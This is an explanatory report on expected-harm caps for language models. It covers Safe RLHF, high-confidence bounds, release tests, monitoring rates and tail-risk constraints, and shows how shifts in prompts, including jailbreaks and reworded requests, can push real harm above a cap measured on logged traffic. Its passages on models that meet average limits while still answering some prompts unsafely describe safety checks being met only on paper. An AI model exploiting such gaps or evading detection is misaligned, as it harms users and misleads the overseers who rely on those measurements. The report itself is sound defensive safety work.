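# When limits on expected harm, measured on logged traffic, fail for new prompts

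## What is an expected-harm cap?

An expected-harm cap limits the average harm in a language model's responses over a stated distribution of prompts. A developer whose chatbot serves millions of people cannot read every answer, and some answers will contain instructions for a crime, abuse or forbidden sexual content. The cap sets how much of this the developer will accept on average. To check it, the developer takes a sample of prompts, often ones that users have already sent, has the model answer them, grades the answers for harm and averages the grades. This average describes only the sampled prompts. Users later send different ones, and the average harm may then exceed the cap even though the model has not changed.

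### Terms and formula

A prompt, x, is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions from the developer. A response, y, is the text or action the model produces. The same prompt can lead to different responses because the model normally picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has computed. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) therefore defines a language model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. This map is usually written π, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x.

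A grader, either a person or a model, reads a prompt x and a response y and assigns a harm score c(x, y), here from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). A prompt's harm rate, h(x), is the average score over all the responses the model might give to it. For example, if a model explains how to forge a prescription in 3 of every 100 responses to a question, and those responses score 1 while the rest score 0, the question's harm rate is 0.03.

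Prompts have a distribution too, since some kinds are common and others rare. P stands for the distribution of logged traffic, the prompts or conversations that the developer has on record and measures. Q stands for the distribution of new traffic, the prompts that the model meets later. With τ for the threshold, the cap is

E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ, with x ∼ P and y ∼ π(· | x).

The cap requires the grader's expected score to be at most τ when the model answers a randomly chosen logged prompt once. Since h(x) already averages over responses, this means the mean of h(x) over P must be at most τ. If the grader gives only zeros and ones, a τ of 0.001 permits an average of one harmful response in a thousand.

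Very different models can meet the same cap. Suppose one model goes wrong once in 2,000 tries on every prompt, while another always goes wrong on one kind of request, which makes up one prompt in 2,000, and is harmless on the rest. Both go wrong at an average rate of 0.0005, but the second model's average is low only because that kind of request is rare.

### Caps as training constraints

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea to the training of language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of shaping a model's behaviour. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to give responses with a high predicted reward. But a single preference combines judgments about helpfulness and harm. A full answer to a question about committing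 murder, for example, is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives positive scores to responses it classes as harmful and negative scores to the rest.

Dai and colleagues first required a cost of zero or less for every response to every prompt, which is stricter than a cap on expected harm. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they replaced it with a limit on the mean cost and maximised the mean reward subject to that limit. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, enforces the limit, and training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm raises λ when a moving average of the cost scores exceeds the limit, which penalises harmful responses more,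 and lowers λ when the average falls below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones still did worse than adjusting λ during training.

After three rounds of this training, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation set. Alpaca-7B is a small open model that started with little safety training. The evaluation prompts came from a list of 14 harm categories, from public datasets and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The 2.45% rate is therefore not an estimate of the rate among ordinary users, who mostly ask about other things. The training also limited the mean of the cost model's scores, which is a looser constraint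 than limiting the share of harmful responses. The scores have no fixed range, so a batch of very safe answers could offset some harmful ones.

Training under a constraint also doesn't ensure that the finished model satisfies it. As Li and colleagues point out, methods that alternate between adjusting the model and the multiplier can circle around the solution without settling. Even in a very simple mathematical example, the successive versions spiral outwards and only their average over time converges, but developers release the last version.

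A developer can also apply the multiplier without retraining the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a frozen model write several candidate answers to each prompt and selected the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. They set λ on a small sample of prompts so that the expected cost just met τ. They warn that this λ may be wrong if those prompts differ from the ones in deployment. They also warn that an average can miss rare but severe failures, a weakness that constraints on tail risk address.

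### Caps as release tests

The simplest release test uses a fixed set of prompts and a numerical threshold. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs one such test, the AILuminate safety benchmark. Its top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the rules, as judged by a combination of several open safety models. MLCommons notes that version 1.0 covered only English and left out hazards that need a long context or repeated interactions to appear. The 0.1% threshold therefore applies to short exchanges in English.

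xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set limits of this type in August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes both criteria and dismisses the thresholds as "near-meaningless", on the ground that meeting them provides little evidence of safety. xAI (2025) itself acknowledged in its framework that the range of applications is so large, and growing so fast, that nobody can easily anticipate what the public will do with a model.

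A measured average below τ may also be luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in a method called HC-RLHF, which extends Safe RLHF. The developer chooses a tolerated probability of error, δ, and the method then goes through these steps:

1. It splits the prompts into two sets.
2. It trains a candidate model on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic cap: the mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must stay below τ.
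3. The candidate answers the prompts of the second set, which had no part in its training, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. From these m scores the method computes an upper bound on the true expected cost: the sample mean plus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a number from Student's t-distribution that grows as δ shrinks.
5. If the bound is no higher than the limit, the method returns the candidate. If it is higher, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

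The split matters because a model trained to score well on one set of prompts will look better on those prompts than it is. To illustrate the bound, suppose a grader scores each response 0 or 1 and marks 40 responses to 4,000 held-out prompts as harmful, a measured rate of 1%. With δ at 5%, the upper bound is about 1.26%, so the candidate passes a cap of 1.5% but fails one of 1.2%, even though the measured rate is below both.

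The method guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds τ is at most δ. This probability covers all runs of the procedure, including those that end in "No Solution Found", which count as safe. If the method rarely returned a model, the proportion of returned models that exceed the cap could therefore be greater than δ. The guarantee applies to the average score from the learned cost model, not to any single response, and that score may differ from what people would call harmful. The proof also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. For costs with known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality provides the same kind of guarantee without that assumption.

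In 30 trials with δ set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the cap. If the trials can be treated as independent, 30 successes rule out failure rates above roughly 10%. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show that the method fails less often than the theorem allows. In one further trial at each of five thresholds, the models from HC-RLHF met all five, while those from Safe RLHF broke the two strictest.

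Chittepu and colleagues state that the bound also assumes "a stationary prompt distribution between training and deployment". They write that harmful prompts that were rare in the data may become common, and that users may reword their requests to evade detection. The bound applies to the average over P, and its proof does not involve Q.

### Caps as monitoring thresholds

After release, a developer can compute the same average on live traffic each week and intervene when it passes τ. For example, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, a model in ChatGPT, produced disallowed sexual content at a rate of 110.2 per 100,000 assistant turns, or about one turn in 900. That rate would slightly exceed a cap of 0.1% on this category but stay within a cap of 0.2%.

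The rate is per model response. A rate per conversation or per user would be higher, since each conversation or user accounts for many responses. The traffic came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, Codex and conversations with attached files. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the responses. With some 700,000 turns in the sample, sampling error is only about 4 per 100,000, so the grader and the excluded traffic are larger sources of uncertainty.

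Error rates from release tests are not directly comparable to expected harm on logged traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that the company chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The tests also run without the product's additional safeguards. After launch, OpenAI continues to monitor the same categories of harm and adjusts the safeguards where necessary, and a monitoring cap would add a numerical limit to that practice.

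### New prompts, a new model or a new grader

The average in the formula depends on the prompt distribution P, the model π and the grader's harm score c. A change in any of the three can change the measured harm rate, and each requires a different remedy.

When the developer replaces the model, π changes. The harm rate h(x) may then rise or fall for every prompt, even if users send the same prompts as before. An old measurement is therefore weak evidence about the new model, and the developer has to collect fresh responses. One way is replay, in which the new model answers recorded conversations and its answers are graded. Williams and colleagues use notation that records separately which model wrote the responses and which model was in service when the prompts were sent.

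Changing the grader can change the measured rate even when the responses stay the same. When OpenAI's graders changed, Williams and colleagues had to recompute the older GPT-5's test results before comparing it with its successors. The GPT-6 Astra card cautions that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets all change. In the experiments with the frozen model, Chittepu and colleagues increased the penalty on harm and graded answers to the same 1,024 prompts in two ways. A dedicated cost model measured a clear drop in harmfulness, while GPT-4o-mini measured hardly any. GPT-4o-mini tended to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as a single quality, and its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. A developer could therefore tighten a cap and find a clear improvement with one grader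 but almost none with another.

With new prompts, the prompt distribution changes from P to Q while the model and the grader stay the same. Each prompt keeps its harm rate, so the average changes only because some prompts become more common and others less common. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and this report calls it prompt shift. In practice, the prompts and the model often change together, because launching a new model also attracts new users and new uses. A simple comparison of harm rates before and after the launch combines the two effects.

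Prompts change for ordinary reasons:

- New users arrive, with other habits and purposes, or writing in languages that are rare in the logs.
- The developer connects the model to new tools, or builds it into a new product.
- Elections, wars and disasters prompt questions that nobody asked the month before, and school terms and holidays shift the mix each year.

Williams and colleagues also list changes in privacy rules as a cause of mismatch. New rules can alter which prompts the developer is allowed to sample, so P can change even if users keep sending the same prompts.

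## Why can new prompts break a cap that held on logged ones?

The capped average weights each kind of prompt by its share of the logs, so it rises when the more harmful kinds become more common. How far it rises depends on which prompts become more common and how much the traffic changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer sorts its logged prompts into three kinds. Ordinary prompts are requests for things like recipes or homework help. Sensitive prompts are about subjects such as drugs or weapons, and users mostly send them for legitimate reasons. Adversarial prompts are meant to trick the model into a harmful answer. The figures below are illustrative, and the cap τ is 0.001.

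| Kind of prompt | Harm rate, h | Share of logs, P | Share of new traffic, Q | Density ratio, w = Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 98% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Sensitive | 0.01 | 1.9% | 5% | 2.63 |
| Adversarial | 0.3 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

On the logs, the average harm is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.019 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.000588, which is below the cap. On the new traffic, it is 0.94 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003594, about three and a half times the cap. No prompt's harm rate has changed. Adversarial prompts account for 0.0027 of the increase of 0.003, although they make up only 1% of the new traffic.

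### The gap as a covariance

The density ratio w(x) is how many times more common a prompt is in the new traffic than in the logs. Since Q(x) = w(x)P(x), the new average can be written as an average over the logs:

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(x)h(x) = Σ P(x)w(x)h(x) = E_P[w h].

This step requires stability (h(x) is the same in both kinds of traffic) and overlap (every kind of new prompt also occurs in the logs). The shares in Q add up to 1, so the mean of w over the logs is also 1. Subtracting the old average from the new one therefore gives

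E_Q[h] − E_P[h] = E_P[w h] − E_P[w] E_P[h] = Cov_P(w, h).

The gap between the two averages is the covariance, over the logs, of the density ratio and the harm rate. It is positive if the prompts that become more common tend to be the more harmful ones. The shift breaks the cap only if the covariance exceeds the slack, τ − E_P[h]. In the example the covariance is 0.003006 and the slack is 0.000412.

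A large shift can also be harmless. Suppose exam season raises ordinary requests for revision notes from 1% to 10% of traffic, while all other kinds of prompt shrink in proportion. The density ratio for these requests is 10, the same as for the adversarial prompts above, and a larger share of the traffic has changed (9% instead of 4%). Yet the average harm falls from 0.000588 to about 0.00054. An alarm that only measures how different the new traffic looks would go off for the exam season and might miss the attacks.

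### Three bounds on the new average

A developer who doesn't know w for every prompt may still be able to limit the size of the shift. Different measures of size lead to different bounds.

If no prompt becomes more than W times as common, then the average harm on new traffic, E_P[w h], is at most W times the logged average, E_P[h]. With W = 10, the new average is at most 10 × 0.000588 = 0.00588. Given W, the developer can compute this bound from the average they have already measured.

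The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares in P and Q, here (0.04 + 0.031 + 0.009)/2 = 0.04. It is the share of traffic that would have to change kind to turn P into Q. Because harm rates lie between 0 and 1, the new average is at most 0.000588 + 0.04, about 0.0406. This bound is very loose because it allows for 4% of prompts going from never causing harm to always causing it. If the developer knows that no prompt has a harm rate above 0.3, the bound drops to about 0.0126.

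The chi-square divergence is the variance of w over the logs, which is 0.133 in the example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. These are 0.365 for w and 0.00957 for h, so the gap is at most 0.0035 and the new average at most about 0.0041. A shift that made adversarial prompts 12 times as common and sensitive ones 1.4 times as common would have the same chi-square divergence and reach this bound. But to use the bound, the developer has to know the standard deviation of h. Adversarial prompts account for 98% of h's variance, and a sample of 4,000 logged prompts would contain about four of them.

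The largest ratio also shows how far traffic can shift with the cap still guaranteed to hold. Since 0.001/0.000588 is about 1.7, the cap holds for every shift in which no prompt becomes more than 1.7 times as common. To guarantee the cap for a tenfold increase by the same reasoning, the developer would have to lower the logged average to 0.0001, and ordinary prompts alone contribute 0.000098.

### A clean test without a limit on the shift

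All three bounds assume a limit on how far Q can be from P. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a test proves nothing about deployment without an assumption linking the two distributions. Suppose a model causes harm only on a set of prompts A, which makes up a tiny share of the test distribution but nearly all deployment traffic. The test will probably find no harm, and the true average harm is close to zero on the test distribution but close to one in deployment.

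A less extreme change can also break the cap. Suppose a set of prompts A makes up one in a million logged prompts and has a harm rate of 1. A test on 4,000 logged prompts would miss A more than 99% of the time. If someone then publishes a trick that relies on such prompts and they grow to 1% of traffic, they alone add 0.01 to the average harm, which is ten times the cap in the example. The density ratio of A is then 10,000, and the test result can't rule out that value.

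This proof shows what is possible, but not how likely such shifts are. Kaur also compared two adversarial benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 with one another but about 0.06 with the real queries. Such benchmarks are therefore poor samples of ordinary use. They may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those. A developer's own logs are probably a much better guide to next month's traffic than either benchmark, but that is still an assumption about Q, and the developer needs evidence for it from outside the harm measurement.

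### Training uses up the slack

So far the harm rates have been fixed, but training against a cap changes them and can make the model more vulnerable to a shift. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier λ falls once the average cost is below the limit. Dai and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it avoids pursuing harmlessness at the expense of everything else. In their third round, the model was already safe enough by their measure, and training mostly preserved its harmlessness. But the gap between the average cost and the limit is also what keeps a model under the cap when the prompts shift. If the average is exactly τ, any shift with a positive covariance breaks the cap.

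The average harm on new traffic also depends on which prompts the extra harm falls on. In the example, one model could use all the slack on adversarial prompts, raising their harm rate from 0.3 to 0.712, and another could use it all on ordinary prompts, raising their rate from 0.0001 to about 0.0005. Both models would average 0.001 on the logs, but on the new traffic the first would average 0.0077 and the second 0.0040.

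Rare prompts have little influence on λ. For a given λ, a prompt's frequency doesn't change the best way to answer it, because frequency scales the answer's reward and harm equally. But λ depends on the average harm across training prompts. If adversarial prompts are rare in training, they add little to that average, so λ stays low and the model has less incentive to refuse them. If they were ten times as common, the average would exceed the cap, and λ would rise until the model refused more often.

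Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this kind of trade-off "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their simplest example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. With equal weights the mean cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though it always answers the second prompt unsafely. If the second prompt made up more than two thirds of the traffic, the mean would exceed the limit.

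Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models, which met the limit on average cost but still gave unsafe responses. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had a mean cost of −12.50, far below the limit of 0, but 9.4% of its responses were unsafe (cost above 0). For Llama3.2-3B, the mean was −6.92 and 23.3% of responses were unsafe. They also started with a model that met the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. This is partly due to the cost scale, on which negative scores for safe responses offset positive scores for harmful ones. A harm score from 0 to 1 doesn't allow that offset, but its average can still be low if harm is rare on common prompts and frequent on rare ones.

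Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, sets all negative costs to zero before averaging, so a safe response can't offset an unsafe one. It reduced the share of unsafe responses to 3.9% for Alpaca-7B and 8.5% for Llama3.2-3B. If that share had reached zero for every training prompt, no new mixture of those prompts could have caused harm. Peng and colleagues call finding such a model "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

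### Capping the worst prompts

If every prompt met the cap, h(x) ≤ τ, any mixture of prompts would meet it too. In the example, this would require the harm rate on adversarial prompts to fall from 0.3 to 0.001. A less demanding option is to cap the mean harm rate over the fraction α of prompts with the highest harm rates. This mean is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks and insurers use to measure average loss in the worst cases.

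With α = 10%, the worst tenth of the logs consists of all the adversarial prompts (0.1% of the logs), all the sensitive ones (1.9%) and enough ordinary ones to fill the remaining 8%. Its mean harm rate is

(0.001 × 0.3 + 0.019 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.0001)/0.1 = 0.00498.

The CVaR is also the highest average harm that a limited shift in prompts can cause. Suppose an opponent wants to cause as much harm as possible and can change the traffic freely, except that no prompt may become more than 10 times as common (w ≤ 10). The opponent raises the most harmful prompts, the adversarial ones, to 1% of traffic, then raises sensitive prompts to 19%, and ordinary prompts fill the remaining 80%. This traffic is the worst tenth of the logs scaled up to the whole, so its average harm is the same 0.00498, and no other shift with w ≤ 10 gives a higher average. Capping the CVaR at level α is therefore the same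 as capping the average harm under every shift with w ≤ 1/α.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use this equivalence to test finished models. They consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, which is the same condition as w ≤ 1/α. They also look for the smallest α at which the worst-case average is still acceptable. In the example this is about 54%, so the cap holds for every shift with w up to 1.84. That is slightly better than the 1.7 obtained from the average alone, because the worst-case calculation also accounts for how harm varies between kinds of prompt. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) covers other limits on the shift, such as one on the chi-square divergence. The worst case is then a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

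A tail cap can make a model less useful. Even if the model in the example refused every adversarial prompt, the worst tenth of the logs would still have a mean harm rate of 0.00198, about twice the cap. The developer would also have to make the answers to sensitive prompts safer, and the easiest way to do that is to refuse more legitimate questions.

Measuring the tail is also harder than measuring the mean, because the developer can't observe h(x) directly and sees only one or a few graded responses per prompt. Taking the worst 10% of responses instead of the worst 10% of prompts gives a different quantity. If grades are only 0 or 1 and harmful responses are rare, all of them fall in the worst tenth, whose mean is then exactly ten times the overall mean, or 0.00588. This is the largest-ratio bound again, so a cap on it is a stricter cap on the average. To obtain the sharper figure of 0.00498,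 the developer has to estimate harm rates for prompts with shared attributes. To do this, Li, Namkoong and Xia train a predictor of the loss on one part of the data, then calculate the tail average on the other part with a correction for the predictor's errors.

Some methods described as risk-averse use yet another tail, the worst responses to each prompt. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model whose risk aversion users can adjust with each request. Their objective takes the worst share α of the possible responses to each prompt, then averages the results over the training prompts. This discourages rare bad answers, but the prompts keep their training-data weights, so the objective gives no protection if harmful prompts become more common.

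### Stricter constraints in training

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on a model's mean harm score, or "cost", with a constraint on the whole distribution of scores. Its method, RAD, compares the model in training with a reference model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no safety training. RAD ranks each model's scores from lowest to highest and compares the scores at the same rank. If the score of the model in training is no higher at any rank, its distribution is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

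Exact dominance is difficult to train for, so RAD adds up the gaps at the ranks where the new model has the lower cost and requires the total to reach a set amount. Weights determine which ranks count most, and putting all the weight on the highest 10% of costs targets the CVaR. The total leaves out any ranks where the new model is worse, so meeting the requirement guarantees a lower tail cost only if the new model is no worse at every rank in the tail.

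Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three training runs for each. They used held-out prompts from BeaverTails, which also supplied the training preferences. The cost model classed 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, as its objective would suggest. Not every weighting improved on Safe RLHF. The version with equal weights reached 92%, and one that concentrated on a single rank reached 88%.

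They then tested the models on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial requests that supplied none of the training data. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses and chose the less harmful one. All seven RAD versions clearly beat the reference model, but so did Safe RLHF. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. A version whose weights rise gradually towards the highest costs won 30.4% and lost 20.7%. Two of the seven lost to Safe RLHF slightly more often than they beat it. This is modest evidence that attention to the tail helps when prompts change. It doesn't show whether any of the models would meet a cap on HarmBench prompts, because a win rate against another model doesn't measure a model's own harm rate.

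*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit on the expected cost but enforces it with a fixed penalty. Its method, CS-RLHF, subtracts λ times any excess over the limit from the expected reward. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. Breaking the limit can then raise the expected reward by at most R, so if λ is at least R/ε, the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by no more than ε. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment and did not use R, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained.

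They considered limiting each individual response but rejected the idea. That would be a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, and training would concentrate on the largest violation, which they call "brittle". A single response that the cost model scored wrongly could dominate training. RePO avoids part of this problem by penalising the average violation instead of the largest. The penalty in CS-RLHF, by contrast, vanishes as soon as the mean is below the limit, so training can still let the mean rise to the limit.

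CS-RLHF nevertheless did much better than Safe RLHF on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Across 120 such prompts, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. CS-RLHF's own cost model graded the responses, using a classifier that Pandit and colleagues had trained on 2,500 labelled examples, including jailbreaks. Human judges also preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness, but by a smaller margin. It won 59% of comparisons on 1,172 prompts, with ties counted as half. The method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so we can't tell from these results how much the penalty contributed. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not remain safe as jailbreaks evolve.

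### Assumptions behind a tail cap

A cap on the worst tenth of prompts covers only shifts whose density ratio w is at most 10. If adversarial prompts in the example rose to 2% of traffic, with sensitive ones at 5%, the density ratio would be 20 and the average harm about 0.0066, above the supposed worst case of 0.00498. The developer has to choose α before seeing the new traffic. *DORO* describes α as the size of the smallest group relative to the whole population, so choosing it requires some idea of how small the groups that matter are.

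The new prompts must also be of kinds that occur in the logs. *DORO* (2021) states this condition formally by requiring Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any set of prompts with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. Reweighting the logs cannot represent a kind of attack that they do not contain. The equivalence between a tail cap and protection against shifts also assumes that h(x) is fixed. If the same kind of prompt becomes more harmful after release, for instance because the model gained access to new tools, even a cap on every logged prompt can fail.

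## When does the harm rate of a prompt stay the same?

Reweighting the logs predicts harm in new traffic only if the harm rates measured on the logs still apply. The harm rate of an exact prompt stays the same as long as the model and the grader do. But exact prompts rarely recur, so a developer has to compare kinds of prompt, such as the ordinary, sensitive and adversarial ones in the worked example. Each kind is a mixture of many prompts, and its harm rate can change when the mixture changes. Stability is the condition that prompts with the same relevant features have the same harm rate under P and under Q. Whether it holds depends largely on which features the developer uses.

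### Causes and correlates of harm

Suppose a developer groups logged prompts by length and finds that long ones have a harm rate of 3%. One in ten long prompts is a jailbreak that works 30% of the time, and the rest are harmless. The developer then launches a document summariser, users start pasting in contracts and essays, and jailbreaks fall to one in a hundred long prompts. The harm rate of long prompts drops to 0.3%, although jailbreaks work as often as before. Length predicted harm only because many long prompts in the old traffic were jailbreaks. If the developer had grouped prompts by whether they were jailbreaks, the jailbreak group's harm rate would have been 30% in both periods.

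What the user asks for, why they ask for it, and what the answer enables them to do all help to produce harm. The relation between these features and harm can stay the same when the features become more or less common. Topic, tone and length may only occur alongside these features, in which case their relation to harm depends on the traffic.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, put the idea in mathematical form. Let Y be an outcome and X_S the set of its direct causes. Then

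Y = g(X_S, ε),

where ε is random noise, independent of X_S, and both g and the distribution of ε are the same in every setting. The causes may become more or less common, but the distribution of Y for given values of X_S doesn't change. Two conditions apply. The set has to include all the direct causes, since the relation may shift if one is missing, and nothing may interfere with Y itself. If Y is the harm score, a change in who sends which prompts meets the second condition. A change of model or grader violates it, because it alters g.

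Medical researchers face the same problem when they apply a trial's results to another population. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the example of a treatment tested in Los Angeles and intended for New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, researchers can calculate its average effect in New York by weighting the effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age. This is the formula E_Q[h] = Σ Q(x)h(x) with ages in place of prompts.

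Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect the outcome, but it correlates with age, which does. New Yorkers at a given skill level may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles at the same level, so the effect at each skill level may not carry over. The right calculation depends on why the skill levels differ. The Los Angeles average applies without adjustment if New Yorkers merely acquire language skills earlier and the two cities have the same ages, but it may not if the ages differ. The researchers can't tell from the data which case holds, because they didn't record age. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability, their term for whether a result carries over, is "a causal, not statistical notion".

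A selection diagram shows the necessary assumptions. It is a graph of causes and effects with an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A developer could draw these arrows into the variables for users' purposes, languages and topics. Leaving out the arrow into harm means assuming that the mechanism producing harm is the same in both populations. The developer has to defend this stability assumption with knowledge of how the model and the product work.

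In text, causes are harder to separate from the features that occur alongside them. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways an irrelevant feature can come to predict an outcome. One is confounding, where a hidden factor affects both. For example, if book reviews are more cheerful than clothing reviews, and their readers are quicker to mark reviews as helpful, cheerful reviews will get more helpful votes even if tone has no effect. The other is selection, where the way the data was collected creates the link. Logged traffic is also a selected sample, since it leaves out users who withhold their data, so a link between tone and harm in the logs may not hold for all users.

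Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if changing Z alone never changes the prediction:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor of helpfulness fails this test if its output changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". In an ordinary dataset each text exists in only one version, so Veitch and colleagues derive indirect statistical checks. Which check is right depends on the causal structure, and enforcing the wrong one may throw away useful information.

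A developer who can run the model can test whether tone affects harm by rewriting a logged prompt more politely, keeping the request the same, and grading new responses. If the model refuses a blunt request but answers a polite version, politeness is a cause of harm for that model, and the developer has to include it among the relevant features.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain causal structures, the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the old data is also the best one on the new data. But their theorem requires each outcome to be equally common in both, which rules out a change in the average harm rate. A developer can therefore use it to help build a harm predictor that ignores misleading cues, but not to show that a cap still holds. They note that a hidden factor may also change how the relevant parts of a text affect the outcome. The relation then differs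 between settings, and nobody can learn it for a new setting from old data.

### Finding stable features in data

A developer who doesn't know the causes of harm can look for features whose relation to harm has stayed the same so far. Invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues, uses data from several environments, which for a chatbot could be months, countries or products. It tests whether each possible set of features has the same relation to harm in every environment, and keeps only the features found in every set that passes. With high probability all of these are direct causes, although the method may miss some causes or return nothing.

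Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with experiments in which biologists switched genes off. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than in normal conditions, so its distribution was not stable by itself. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant.

The test is informative only if the environments differ. If every month's traffic is alike, irrelevant features can pass too. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that when the environments vary enough, the sets that pass are those that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its consequences. Extra features therefore don't reduce stability, as long as none is a consequence of harm, such as a complaint the user files afterwards.

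"Varied enough" means that for each consequence of the outcome, at least one environment changes its link to the outcome, and for each direct cause, at least one environment changes that cause in a way that shows in the outcome. The second condition can fail when an effect reaches its ceiling. For example, if a jailbreak already works almost every time, variation in the other causes of harm doesn't show in the outcome.

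Patel's experiments also show that the tests can be unreliable. They should have rejected a stable set 5% of the time, but two natural designs did so 49% and 100% of the time, and the design Patel chose still rejected stable sets too often. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a relation has changed, unless the developer has checked the test on data where they know the answer.

These methods start from a list of named features. For text or images, researchers have tried to let a neural network find the stable features itself. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) presents one such approach, invariant risk minimisation. It trains a network to represent the data so that the same classifier, applied to the representation, is the best possible in every environment. Researchers hope that only a representation built from stable features can meet this condition.

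Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show how this hope can fail. They analyse a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others, the environmental features, varies between environments. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization is sure to find the right solution only if there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. A developer with logs from 12 countries and 50 such dimensions would have far too few environments. A solution that relies on the environmental features would then satisfy the method's constraint and make fewer errors in training than the right one.

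In the non-linear case, they construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. On the training data, it is nearly indistinguishable from the right solution. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a predictor trained without regard to stability, and if the environmental correlations reverse there, almost all its answers can be wrong. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that even on simpler problems, the practical version of the method can miss natural invariances and generalise worse than ordinary training.

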